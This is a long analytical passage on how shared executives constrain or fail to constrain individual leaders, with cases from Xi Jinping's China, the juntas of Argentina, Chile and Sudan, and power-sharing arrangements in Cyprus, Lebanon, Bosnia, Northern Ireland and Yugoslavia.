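In March 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. Xi could have remained party leader without this change, but it showed that he did not plan to leave. In October 2022, aged 69, he took a third term as general secretary. Two members of the Standing Committee who were only 67, Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, retired. Xi's allies filled the vacancies, leaving a committee whose members owed him their seats and were less likely to outvote him.

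The next purges removed people Xi himself had promoted. The Central Military Commission had seven members after the 2022 congress. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that only two active members, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, remained after the state removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on 28 August 2026. Zhang Shengmin's job had been to enforce discipline in the army. On 21 September the Politburo approved the expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Liu from the party and the armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Zhang Youxia had been a Politburo member and had long seemed to be Xi's closest military ally.

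Gill suggests that a dictator may hesitate to attack colleagues who head the army or the security services, because they could retaliate. Xi removed five such officers in about three years without visible resistance. James Char, a security scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), expects Xi to keep his hold on the army and, through it, on the party. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence official, denies that Xi is concentrating personal power and says that the army has always been under the party's absolute leadership. Xi's personal control of the army is compatible with the party's leadership of it if nobody in the party can overrule him.

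A leader who keeps purging his own appointees may also be insecure or badly informed. Loo (2026), in *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, cites the China scholar Anthony Saich, who thinks Xi may control the political centre but is frustrated by local officials who only pretend to comply. These officials limit what Xi can achieve, but they don't check his power as colleagues could, because they cannot stop him from giving orders.

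The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and endorsed the expulsion of 33 people. Of the 205 full members elected in 2022, only 162 attended, and turnout including alternates was the lowest in decades. IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026) reports that 37 full members, nearly one in five, have been removed since 2022. People's Daily Online's official *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records unanimous praise for the leadership "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core". Observers widely expect the congress in the second half of 2027 to give him a fourth term.

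### Rules and the people behind them

The Soviet decision of 1964 to separate the posts of party leader and premier outlasted every leader who might have wanted to combine them. China's presidential term limit was in the constitution, yet the legislature removed it in 2018 almost without opposition. The difference lay in the power of others to resist the leader, rather than in the rule's legal status. Brezhnev worked beside men who had just removed Khrushchev and knew how to remove a leader again, while nobody who might have refused Xi had both the votes and the soldiers to stop him. The comparison is imperfect because Brezhnev never tried as hard as Xi to overturn the rule that constrained him.

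People who can remove a leader are a useful check only if they stay independent of him and successors replace them when they go. Stalin's appointments ended the Central Committee's independence in the 1920s. China's elders did not depend on the general secretary, but their authority came from the revolution and decades of personal ties, and they could not pass it on. Hu Jintao was the natural person to take over their role after 2012. At the closing session of the 2022 congress, attendants led him from his seat beside Xi, and state media said that he felt unwell. The Swiss parliament avoids both problems because voters choose its members at regular elections.

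## Military juntas in Argentina, Chile and Sudan

Soviet and Chinese leaders who wanted to defeat their colleagues needed generals to support them, or at least not intervene. In a junta, the colleagues are commanders, and each usually commands a whole armed service. He can therefore resist a partner who tries to take over, but he can also start a civil war.

### Argentina's government in thirds

On 24 March 1976 the commanders of Argentina's army, navy and air force overthrew President Isabel Perón. General Jorge Videla, Admiral Emilio Massera and Brigadier Orlando Agosti declared their junta the supreme organ of the state, with the power to appoint and dismiss the president.

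The services divided the government equally, although the army was by far the largest. Each took two of the eight ministries, and civilians ran the other two, economy and education. In place of Congress, a commission of nine officers, three from each service, reviewed draft laws. Each service also took a television channel.

Videla was at first both president and army commander. Massera objected, and in 1978 Videla gave up command of the army and retired from active duty. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) explain in *Military Rule* that officers often demand that a colleague who becomes president retire, because a general on active duty can influence their promotions and retirements. After he retired, Videla no longer had a vote in the junta that could dismiss him.

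General Roberto Viola succeeded General Jorge Videla as president in March 1981, and the junta removed Viola that December. The next president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, kept command of the army, but his generals forced him out in June 1982. General Reynaldo Bignone took over in July. Apart from brief stand-ins, Argentina had four military presidents in a little over six years, and none of them came close to ruling alone.

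These checks protected the officers from one another but did little to protect anyone else. The services ran their own secret prisons. An official commission later documented nearly 9,000 disappearances, and human rights groups put the number as high as 30,000. Geddes and colleagues note that most military rulers leave repression to specialised security agencies, but Argentina's junta spread it across many regular units and individual officers. This probably helped keep the services united, because so many officers had reason to fear a trial.

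Shared power also made it hard for the president to keep his word. In December 1978 Argentina and Chile were close to war over islands near the Beagle Channel. Their foreign ministers agreed in Buenos Aires that the Pope should mediate, and Videla approved, but the junta overruled him the same day. It then ordered an invasion and called it off at the last moment, when the Pope stepped in. Shared power hindered economic policy too. The economy minister, José Martínez de Hoz, wanted to shrink the state, but the officers who ran many state companies resisted.

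The navy had long wanted to take the Falkland Islands from Britain. Its commander, Admiral Jorge Anaya, supported Galtieri's rise to the presidency, and many historians think Anaya expected an invasion in return. Argentine troops landed on 2 April 1982 and surrendered on 14 June. An official inquiry under General Benjamín Rattenbach found that the services had planned and fought with little coordination. Bargaining between the services seems to have made the invasion more likely, though a single dictator might have made the same mistake.

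After the defeat, the navy and air force left the junta, and the army appointed Bignone on its own. The three services re-formed the junta in September, but by then they mainly wanted to leave office on good terms. They gave themselves an amnesty, but Raúl Alfonsín won the election of October 1983 and the new Congress annulled the amnesty. In 1985 a court sentenced Videla and Massera to life in prison.

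### Chile's president and the junta's veto

Chile's junta had four members when it seized power on 11 September 1973: General Augusto Pinochet of the army, Admiral José Merino of the navy, General Gustavo Leigh of the air force and General César Mendoza of the national police. At first they discussed rotating the presidency. But in June 1974 a new statute gave Pinochet executive power, and by the end of the year he was president of the republic. The junta kept the power to make laws, and each law needed the agreement of all its members.

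Most scholars have treated what followed as one-man rule. Pinochet controlled the secret police in practice. He also stayed on active duty, which, according to Geddes and colleagues, gave him control over army promotions and retirements for 16 years and let him build a highly loyal force within a few years.

Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* that Pinochet never dominated the junta as completely as this account suggests. Barros began with the standard view and changed his mind as he read the regime's own papers. They included word-for-word transcripts of the junta's secret sessions, which a retired officer lent him, and legislative files that recorded each commander's objections and amendments. This is much better evidence than outsiders usually have about a dictatorship, though the transcripts contain only what the members were willing to say on the record.

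Leigh's removal is the hardest event to reconcile with Barros's view. Leigh disliked the government's economic policy and wanted a timetable for returning to civilian rule, and he said so to an Italian newspaper. On 24 July 1978 the other three members dismissed him. Most of the air force's generals left with him, and Fernando Matthei, a more junior general, took over the air force and its seat on the junta.

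Pinochet had removed Leigh, his strongest critic, but he had not gained a vote, because the seat still belonged to the air force. Matthei owed his promotion to the purge, yet he had the same veto as Leigh. Barros found that the navy and air force commanders stopped Pinochet when he later tried to combine executive and legislative power. The 1980 constitution was the compromise that ended this dispute. It seemed to outsiders to be designed only to prolong Pinochet's rule, because it left the division of power within the regime unchanged.

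The unanimity rule had limits. It preserved existing arrangements, including Pinochet's presidency, because the army could block any law that reduced his powers. Barros shows that no institution restrained the junta when its members agreed, and that the courts failed to protect people from the mass repression after the coup. The dictatorship killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people.

The constitution required a plebiscite on a single presidential candidate named by the commanders, who chose Pinochet. On 5 October 1988 about 56 per cent of voters voted no. Before the government admitted defeat, Matthei told reporters outside the presidential palace that the "no" side had won. By Matthei's account, Pinochet then asked the commanders for emergency powers and they refused. Pinochet handed over the presidency to the elected Patricio Aylwin in March 1990 but remained commander of the army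 until 1998.

Barros thinks the constitution could bind the dictatorship because no single member could rewrite it. The commanders may also have accepted defeat because they lost little by it. The constitution protected their posts, and the opposition had its own count of the votes, so fraud would have been hard to hide. But these reasons applied less to Pinochet, who was losing the presidency. If he could have decided alone, he might well have tried to stay.

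### Sudan's two armies

In April 2019, after months of protests, Sudan's generals overthrew Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for nearly 30 years. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who commanded the regular army, became head of the ruling council. His deputy was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, usually called Hemedti, who led the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Al-Bashir had built this force out of militias from Darfur, in the west, partly to protect himself from the army. It had its own commanders, recruits and income, some of it from gold.

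In August 2019 Sudan's military rulers agreed to share power on a Sovereignty Council of five officers and six civilians. In October 2021 the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), removed the civilians in a coup. Street protests continued, foreign donors cut off aid, and in December 2022 both men signed a plan to restore civilian government and merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted the merger to take about two years, but Hemedti wanted ten.

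A quick merger would have removed Hemedti's only protection, while a slow one would have given him years to strengthen his force. Neither man could rely on the other's promises, and both had reason to fight before the balance shifted against them. The war began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023.

Burhan dismissed Hemedti as his deputy that May, but Hemedti kept command of the RSF. The army lost most of the capital early in the war and recaptured it in the spring of 2025. Later that year Hemedti's side set up a rival government in Darfur, with him at its head. In October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major base in Darfur, and massacred civilians there. At the start of 2026 the army held the north, the east and the capital, the RSF held almost all of Darfur, and the two were fighting over Kordofan, the region in between. The war had driven more than ten million people from their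 homes. The shared executive had broken up, but neither man had taken over the other's power.

Sudan fits the formal claim that pairs are unstable, but the armed services in Argentina and Chile also quarrelled, yet did not go to war with each other. One difference is that junta seats there belonged to institutions. Argentina's generals could remove Galtieri and keep their army and careers, whereas the RSF was largely a family business that Hemedti ran with his brother. Geddes and colleagues argue that bargains within a junta hold when its members can speak for disciplined subordinates. Hemedti could speak for his men, but he could not retire and let the next officer take his seat.

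### Measuring how far one leader dominates

Datasets that compare many countries define military rule differently. One widely used dataset includes every dictatorship whose leader has ever served in the military, while the dataset of Geddes and colleagues includes only those in which other officers can constrain the leader. For the years 1946 to 2008, the broad definition covers 1,737 country-years (one country in one year) and the narrow one 575. The broad definition groups Argentina's junta with the Ugandan regime of General Idi Amin, who had many of his fellow officers murdered.

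The narrow dataset gives each regime one label for its whole life, so it cannot show a junta gradually turning into one-man rule. A newer index of personalisation can, because researchers answer the same eight yes-or-no questions for every year of a dictatorship. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda describe these questions in *Personalism in Dictatorships*.

- **Army and police:** Does the leader personally control the security apparatus? Does he promote loyal officers or push out others? Has he created an armed force loyal to himself? Does he jail or kill officers without a fair trial?
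- **Party and government:** Does access to office depend on loyalty to him? Has he founded a new ruling party? Does he choose its executive committee? Is that committee absent or a rubber stamp?

A statistical model combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the questions that best separate strong leaders from weak ones. The index works well for open seizures of control but less well for quiet dominance. It records no personalising move by Leonid Brezhnev in his 18 years as Soviet leader, although he slowly rose above his colleagues. Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for 25 years after independence, has an average score of zero.

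A leader's colleagues may also have plenty of power but be too divided to use it. In *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, Kaire (2022) measures this for 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017. Kaire defines the elite's capacity to act as *P* + *C* × *P*, where *P* is how much power the leader shares and *C* is how united the elite is. If *P* is 0.8, a fully united elite scores 1.6 and a completely divided one scores 0.8. If *P* is zero, the elite scores zero however united it is. Kaire concludes that a leader who shares power with many different groups can be safer than one who shares it with a few, because large groups struggle to agree when to challenge him and who should replace him. Adding members to a council may therefore weaken the check on its leader.

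### How leaders gain power over time

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda followed 466 dictators between 1950 and 2010. On average, personalisation rises quickly in a leader's first years and slows after about 20 years. Part of this pattern arises because half of all leaders are gone within about five years, and those who remain in the sample are probably stronger.

Dictators usually start to bring the armed forces under control by promoting loyal officers. Promotions alone were the first step for 139 of them, and 84 per cent of these dictators took it in their first year. Only seven began with purges alone, and they lasted less than four years on average. Another 29 purged as a second step, about six years after the first, and ruled for an average of 16 years.

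Escribà-Folch and Timoneda infer that purges work better once a leader has loyal men in place. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit because a dictator who purges in his seventh year has already survived six, so leaders who fell early are excluded.

One dictator in five, 93 in all, made none of the eight moves. Excluding Brezhnev and Sangoulé Lamizana, who ruled Burkina Faso for 14 years, they lasted 2.7 years on average. Many probably fell before they had a chance to take more power. A link between personalisation and long rule therefore may not show that personalisation keeps dictators in office, because dictators who survive longer also have more time to personalise.

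Failed coups speed up the collapse into single rule, as in Libya. In September 1969 young officers under Muammar Gaddafi overthrew the king. The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* classes this as a regime-changing coup, one that replaces the whole ruling elite and its rules. The officers governed through a twelve-member Revolutionary Command Council chaired by Gaddafi. In 1972 he handed the post of prime minister to another member, Major Jallud, and in 1974 he gave up his remaining administrative duties. He still commanded the armed forces, but his power seemed to be shrinking.

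In 1975 some members of Libya's ruling council and other officers tried to overthrow Gaddafi and failed. He purged the council, which shrank from twelve members to five, and abolished it in 1977. He gave sensitive military posts to members of his tribe and later to his family. Libya's personalisation score rose by 62 per cent after the failed coup.

The same thing happens elsewhere on a smaller scale. A dictator's score rises by an average of 0.009 in a normal year, but by 0.06 in a year when he survives a coup attempt. Across 139 failed coups, the estimated typical score rises from 0.37 when the coup fails to 0.50 two years later. Most of the increase comes from greater control of the armed forces rather than the party. Assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil war have no similar effect, which suggests that only challenges from inside the regime produce it.

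A failed coup shows the leader which colleagues were disloyal and gives him a reason to remove them. It also frightens the colleagues who stayed out of it. If another faction nearly took over, they may prefer a stronger leader to the risk of losing everything. The failure also makes further coup threats less believable for a while.

It is harder to show that the failed coup itself causes the rise. To test this, researchers used the synthetic control method, as Altman did for Uruguay, and built the comparison group from leaders who had no failed coup. A year after the coup, leaders who had survived one scored about 0.06 higher than the comparison group. Over a leader's whole time in office, the estimated effect is smaller and statistically weak.

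Algeria shows another difficulty, since the failed coup that gave its ruler an opportunity to take more power was partly a response to his already taking it from his colleagues. Colonel Houari Boumédiène took power in 1965 at the head of a council of 26. By June 1967 he was avoiding its meetings because his opponents had a majority, and on 10 December he dismissed or reassigned five members. Colonel Tahar Zbiri, who led the rival faction, attempted a coup four days later. After it failed, Boumédiène abolished the general staff and took direct command of the armed forces, and his score rose from 0.43 to 0.59.

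Libya and Algeria also show the danger of using a coup to check a colleague's ambition. A coup may restore the balance, but it usually strengthens the leader if it fails, and roughly half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed.

### Why collegial juntas end sooner

Juntas in which officers constrain their leader do not usually last long. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz recorded the start and end of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. Under collegial military rule, a leader had a 16 to 20 per cent chance of losing office each year, and the regime had about a 13 per cent chance of ending. If the regime's risk of ending stayed constant, half of these regimes would be gone within five years.

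How they end is less discouraging. The figures below, from *Military Rule*, are shares of the regimes that ended, except in the last column, which covers elections that accompanied a change of regime.

| Type of regime | Ended by force | Became a democracy | Rulers stood in the transitional election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collegial military | about 43% | nearly 62% | 19% |
| Dominant party | 64% | under 45% | 83% |
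| Personalist | over 90% | 36% | 78% |

"By force" includes coups as well as uprisings, rebellions and invasions. The personalist group includes civilian dictators as well as generals who rule alone.

Geddes and colleagues argue that many officers value the unity of the armed forces more than staying in government, so they would rather return to barracks than let political disputes split the army. A dictator who rules alone does not have that option. In the years covered, 69 per cent of personalist leaders went into exile, were imprisoned or died violently after losing office. For military leaders, the figure was 37 per cent when democracy followed and 63 per cent when another dictatorship did.

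*Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* distinguishes collegial juntas from military strongmen and finds that only the juntas are unusually fragile. They are more likely than other autocracies to become democracies, but not more likely to give way to a different dictatorship. Their leaders also face a higher risk of removal. Forced removals usually happen through reshuffling coups, in which officers replace the leader but keep the regime.

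The link between juntas and democracy may partly reflect when and where juntas ruled. Juntas were most common at the height of the Cold War and declined from the 1980s, when many other dictatorships were also giving way to elections. Countries that produce juntas also differ from other countries. Kim (2019), in *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes*, finds that lasting territorial disputes make collegial military rule more likely but have no clear effect on strongman rule. Kim attributes this to the large, united armies that such threats create. A united army may be better able both to keep its leader in check and to give up power in an orderly way, in which case collegial rule is not the only cause of the peaceful ending.

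The same unity can endanger a later democracy. Kim (2021), in *Previous Military Rule and Democratic Survival*, finds that democracies are more likely to collapse after a collegial junta than after a military strongman, because the army stays organised and politically powerful. In Argentina, for example, the officers who took power in 1966 handed over to an elected government in 1973, and the armed forces overthrew it three years later.

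### How many juntas became one-man rule?

None of these studies reports what share of juntas became one-man rule, ended in elections or persisted. To find out, a researcher would have to list every junta on the day it took power and follow each to its end. The main dataset instead labels a regime by how it was mostly run, so it probably misses cases where one man quickly took control, as do historians' lists of shared executives.

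Some juntas do follow the path Gordon Tullock predicted. Geddes and colleagues write that leadership tends to be collegial just after officers seize power, and that strongmen usually emerge later, through bargaining and conflict. They also report that strongmen account for about half of all dictatorships led by officers. This does not mean that half of all juntas fell to one member, because the figure seems to count years of rule, so long dictatorships count for more than short ones. If strongmen lasted twice as long as juntas, half of the years would correspond to only a third of the regimes. Some strongmen may also never have shared power.

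The figure for elections is better but still too favourable. Nearly 62 per cent of the collegial regimes that ended became democracies, but this leaves out juntas that had already turned into something else. Suppose that 100 juntas take power, a third of them turn into one-man rule, and all eventually end, becoming democracies at the rates in the table. About 42 would go straight from collegial rule to democracy, and another 12 would become democracies after a period of one-man rule. The one-third share is only illustrative, and a different share would change both results.

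If collegial juntas faced a constant 13 per cent risk of ending each year, about a quarter would still be in power after ten years. Long-lived regimes can be misleading evidence of how long collegial rule lasts. Kim cites Myanmar's 52 years of military rule as an example of government by the military as an institution, but General Ne Win dominated the first half of that period. Conversely, Barros argues that scholars should not use Pinochet's sixteen and a half years in Chile as evidence that one-man rule lasts longer, because the junta stayed collegial throughout.

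## Power shared between ethnic and religious communities

Pinochet could remove General Leigh from Chile's junta, but he could not remove the air force's seat. Some divided countries similarly reserve seats for ethnic or religious communities, so a community keeps its share of power whoever leads it. These governments often fail, but one member seldom takes over the others' power. More often, they stop making decisions, lose their members or collapse into war.

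### Lijphart's four elements

The Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart introduced the term consociational democracy for such systems in the late 1960s. In *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (1998), he names four elements they share.

- **Grand coalition:** the government includes representatives of all the important rival groups.
- **Mutual veto:** a minority can stop decisions that affect its most vital interests, under a written rule or by custom.
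- **Proportionality:** each group's share of seats and public jobs roughly matches its size.
- **Communal autonomy:** each group runs as many of its own affairs as possible, such as its schools.

If every group has a veto, the government could struggle to get anything done. Lijphart argues that leaders will still make concessions because they all want to preserve a system that keeps the peace, according to *Democracy in plural societies*, adambrown.info's notes on his 1977 book. This works only if leaders fear a breakdown more than a bad compromise. A group that wants to leave the state, or expects to win a war, has much less reason to give way.

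Lijphart lists eleven countries whose leaders chose power-sharing between 1840 and 1994, mostly amid great tension or violence. Nearly all worked it out without knowing of earlier examples, which Lijphart takes as strong evidence that it was the rational choice. But Wolff and Cordell write in *Power sharing* that, of eight classic cases, four (Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and, so far, Belgium) have had long periods of stable democracy and four (Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia) have not.

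### The Netherlands, where the divisions faded

In the early twentieth century, Dutch Catholics, orthodox Protestants, socialists and liberals lived largely separate lives. The Dutch called these groups pillars, and most had their own newspapers, trade unions and clubs. The religious parties wanted the state to fund church schools on the same terms as public ones, while the socialists and many liberals wanted votes for all men. In 1917 the party leaders agreed to both demands and also introduced proportional representation.

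For the next half-century, the pillars ran their own schools and later their own broadcasters. They received public money and airtime roughly in proportion to their size. No law gave them a veto, but leaders tried not to outvote a pillar on something it considered vital. The grand coalition was the weakest of the four elements, since the socialists did not join a cabinet until 1939.

In the 1960s church attendance fell, television brought each pillar's programmes into the others' homes, and voters began to leave their parents' parties. The three main religious parties won 49 per cent of the vote in 1963 and 31 per cent in 1972. The old arrangement faded without anyone overthrowing it. The rules of 1917 also made this easier because they reserved no fixed share for any religion, so a pillar that lost members lost seats and money too.

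Critics have long doubted that power-sharing kept the Dutch from fighting. None of the pillars had an army or wanted a state of its own, so they might have lived in peace anyway. The case shows that power-sharing can end quietly when people stop caring about the divisions behind it, but it is much weaker evidence that power-sharing can prevent a war.

### Cyprus and Lebanon

Cyprus became independent in 1960 with a Greek Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, Fazıl Küçük. The two communities elected them separately, and either man could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Turkish Cypriots made up about 18 per cent of the population but received three of the ten ministries and 30 per cent of civil service posts. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek and Turkish Cypriot deputies.

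In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot deputies blocked the renewal of taxes, partly because the government was slow to fill the jobs reserved for Turkish Cypriots. Küçük vetoed plans for a mixed army. The constitutional court had a neutral president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff. In 1963 it ruled against both sides in a dispute over separate town councils, but it could not make either community obey. Forsthoff resigned soon afterwards.

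That November Makarios proposed thirteen amendments to the constitution, one of which would have abolished both vetoes. Fighting broke out in December, and the Turkish Cypriots left the government. The two sides still dispute whether the Turkish Cypriots walked out or the Greek Cypriots forced them out. Makarios then governed without them, which comes close to consolidation, but he did not control the areas where Turkish Cypriots had gathered. In 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, Turkey invaded and occupied more than a third of the island, which has remained divided.

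In Lebanon, an unwritten pact of 1943 reserved the presidency for a Maronite Christian, the post of prime minister for a Sunni Muslim and the post of speaker of parliament for a Shia Muslim. Christians received six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims, a ratio based on the 1932 census, the last the state has held. Muslims came to outnumber Christians, but the shares stayed the same, and in 1975 a civil war began that killed about 150,000 people in fifteen years. The unequal shares were only one cause. Palestinian armed groups had bases in the country, and Syria and Israel sent in troops.

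The Taif Agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. It kept the division of the three top posts but called for an eventual end to sectarian shares. Major cabinet decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a bloc with more than a third of the ministers can stop them.

Lebanese deputies can also block a presidential election by staying away. Parliament has 128 members, and its leaders interpret the constitution as requiring 86 to be present for the vote. Lebanon had no president for six months in 2007 and 2008, for 29 months from May 2014 and for 26 months from October 2022. Between November 2007 and January 2025, the post was empty about 30 per cent of the time.

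The last of these vacancies ended in January 2025, after a war with Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the armed Shia party. Parliament elected the army commander, Joseph Aoun, for a term that runs until January 2031. In August 2025 the cabinet told the army to prepare a plan for disarming Hezbollah. Shia ministers walked out, but their colleagues went ahead. A cabinet majority could override the ministers, but Hezbollah refused to comply, and its fighters gave it a veto outside the cabinet.

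### Bosnia and Northern Ireland

The Dayton Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created a presidency of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. The chair rotates every eight months, and the members are supposed to decide by consensus. If they cannot, two of them can outvote the third, who then has three days to declare that the decision harms a vital interest. A Serb member's objection goes to the parliament of Republika Srpska, the Serb-run half of the country, and a Bosniak's or Croat's goes to that community's delegates in the other half's parliament. The decision is blocked only if two thirds of those legislators support the objection within ten days.

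Bosnia also has an unusually strong outside arbiter. Since 1997 an international official, the High Representative, has been able to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. High Representatives removed two Croat members of the presidency, Ante Jelavić in 2001 and Dragan Čović in 2005. This power can break a deadlock, but it also lets local leaders avoid unpopular compromises and blame a foreigner for the result. After the 2018 election, the parties still needed 14 months to form a national government.

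The case of Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska and a former member of the national presidency, showed the limits of the High Representative's power. In February 2025 a court convicted Dodik of defying the High Representative and banned him from office for six years. He lost his post that August, but his ally Siniša Karan narrowly won the November election to replace him. Denis Bećirović, Željko Komšić and Željka Cvijanović were elected to the national presidency in 2022, for terms running to the general election of October 2026.

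The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 created Northern Ireland's power-sharing executive and ended three decades of violence that had killed about 3,500 people. A First Minister and a deputy First Minister, one unionist and one nationalist, lead the executive with equal powers despite their titles. If one resigns, the other loses office too, so either can bring down the executive without being able to take it over.

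The British government suspended Northern Ireland's executive several times between 2000 and 2002, the last time for more than four and a half years, amid disputes over whether the Irish Republican Army had given up violence. In 2017 Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, resigned over a badly run heating subsidy. Paul Givan of the Democratic Unionist Party resigned in 2022 over trade rules that followed Britain's departure from the European Union. Northern Ireland lacked a full executive for about 40 per cent of the time between December 1999 and February 2024.

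Yet the war did not return. Civil servants kept departments running, and the British parliament could pass budgets and urgent laws, a fallback Cyprus lacked in 1963. The executive resumed work in February 2024 under Michelle O'Neill, the first nationalist First Minister, and the unionist Emma Little-Pengelly. The next regular election is due in May 2027.

### Yugoslavia's eight-member presidency

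Josip Broz Tito, who had led Yugoslavia since the Second World War, did not want a single successor. Under the constitution of 1974, the assemblies of the six republics and of Serbia's two provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina, each chose one member of a collective presidency. The head of the Communist party was also a member until 1988. Tito remained president for life and made the main decisions himself, so the collective presidency began to lead the country only when he died in May 1980.

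Yugoslavia's presidency commanded the army, and its chair rotated every year in a fixed order. Šturanović (2024), in *Federalizam po Ustavu SFRJ iz 1974. godine*, argues that the constitution blocked federal decisions by requiring consensus, which gave every republic and province a veto. This argument fits the federal parliament better than the presidency, which could usually act with five of its eight votes, though some military decisions needed six.

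This worked tolerably well for ten years. The chair changed hands on time every May, even as inflation and foreign debt grew. The members agreed on some harsh measures, including states of emergency in Kosovo in 1981 and 1989. They all belonged to the same Communist party, which could settle many quarrels privately. That party broke up in January 1990. Elections later that year brought nationalists to power in Slovenia and Croatia, so members of the presidency answered to governments with opposing aims.

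Slobodan Milošević, who led Serbia from the late 1980s, never sat on the presidency, but he gained influence over half of its seats. *The Transformation of Yugoslav Politics*, a chapter in Sabrina Ramet's history of Yugoslav federalism, mentions the mass demonstrations by his supporters that shook the governments of Vojvodina, Kosovo and Montenegro. At his trial before the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the Yugoslav wars, prosecutors said that he had gained control over the leaders of all three, but he died before the judges reached a verdict. Their three seats and Serbia's own gave him up to four votes, which was enough to block a decision but not to pass one.

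### The votes of 1991

By March 1991 Slovenes had voted for independence and their republic had stopped sending recruits to the federal army. Croatia was building up its own forces, and armed Serbs there were fighting its police. Serbia's Borisav Jović chaired the federal presidency. On 9 March, when the opposition held large demonstrations against Milošević in Belgrade, officials telephoned the presidency's other members for permission to use the army. Jović's diary, which Peščanik quotes, suggests that he had the tanks sent out first and expected the presidency to approve this the next day.

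Three days later Jović summoned the members to a military command post. General Veljko Kadijević, the defence secretary, asked them to declare a nationwide state of emergency, mobilise troops and disarm illegal units. Slovenia's member, Drnovšek, left an account of these meetings with extracts from the transcripts. *March Sessions of the Presidency in the JNA HQ* describes generals sitting around the room while cameras filmed everyone who objected.

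The members from Serbia, Montenegro and Vojvodina supported the plan, and those from Slovenia, Croatia, Macedonia, Bosnia and Kosovo rejected it. Bogić Bogićević of Bosnia and Riza Sapunxhiu of Kosovo showed particular courage in voting against it. Bogićević was a Serb, and Serbia already ruled Kosovo by force. According to Drnovšek, both men had received threats, and Sapunxhiu's two sons were serving in the army.

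Jović resigned on 15 March, and the members from Montenegro and Vojvodina followed. The Roanoke Times' *Yugoslavian Leader Resigns* (1991) reports that Jović refused to go along with decisions that he said were breaking up the country. Drnovšek, an opponent of Jović, thought he wanted to leave a vacuum for the army to fill. The transcript partly supports this interpretation, because the day before he resigned, Jović told the generals that the presidency could no longer command them and asked them to take this into account.

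The other five met anyway, under Croatia's Stipe Mesić, and the army did not act. Within days Serbia's parliament rejected Jović's resignation, and he returned as chair. Parliament also dismissed Sapunxhiu and replaced him with a man who, in Drnovšek's words, "operated entirely as a puppet of the Serbian regime". The presidency was now split four to four.

On 15 May it was Mesić's turn to become president, normally a formality. The members from Serbia, Kosovo and Vojvodina voted against him and Montenegro's abstained, which left him one vote short of the five he needed. A second attempt two days later also failed, and Mesić walked out with the members from Slovenia and Macedonia. As the Los Angeles Times' *Yugoslavia Leadership Falls Apart* (1991) reported, the country had lost its last forum for negotiating a way out of civil war.

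Mesić finally took office on 1 July, after European governments pressured Serbia. By then Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence and the army was fighting in Slovenia. *Civil War*, another chapter of Ramet's book, describes how the generals ignored Mesić's repeated orders to stop the army's attacks in Croatia. In October the four members on Serbia's side declared themselves an "incomplete presidency" and proclaimed an immediate danger of war, according to the Serbian Digest's *The Chronology of Disintegration*. They went on meeting until 1992, when Serbia and Montenegro formed a smaller Yugoslavia. The wars that followed the breakup killed well over 100,000 people.

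The deadlock in May certainly made a settlement harder. But in March the presidency had worked as a shared executive should, when five members stopped the chairman and the generals from imposing military rule. A single president with Jović's views could have declared the emergency at once. Nobody knows whether that would have prevented a war or started one sooner. The members disagreed about whether Yugoslavia should exist at all, and no voting rule could have made the losing side accept the answer. Jović told Drnovšek that they would not agree even after a century of debate.

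### Why deadlock is more likely than takeover

A leader who wants to take over a communal government faces a whole community, which will normally replace any representative he removes. He cannot lawfully abolish its veto without its consent. He could use force, but the community may have its own territory, police or militia, and sometimes a foreign ally. Makarios governed Cyprus without the Turkish Cypriots, Milošević tried to dominate Yugoslavia, and both ended up with smaller countries.

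A reserved seat protects a community only if the community controls it, so an easier way to get around a veto is to choose who holds it. Serbia did this in 1991 when it replaced Kosovo's member of the Yugoslav presidency without asking the Albanians who made up most of Kosovo's population. Burundi's 2005 constitution reserves 40 per cent of ministries and lower-house seats for the Tutsi minority and the rest for the Hutu majority, but the mainly Hutu ruling party filled many of the Tutsi places with its own members. The quotas were still in force when President Pierre Nkurunziza took a disputed third term in 2015, and they did not stop him.

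Many Bosnian Croats make a related complaint about Željko Komšić, who won the Croat seat in the presidency four times with help from many Bosniak voters. The case is less clear than Kosovo's because Komšić is a Croat and won under the existing rules, but it still shows how hard it is to say who may speak for a community.

Giving every member a veto can block many proposals that would pass by majority vote. If each member independently accepts 80 per cent of proposals, three members deciding by majority would pass about 90 per cent, but only 51 per cent if each had a veto. Eight members would pass 94 per cent if five votes were enough, but only 17 per cent if each had a veto.

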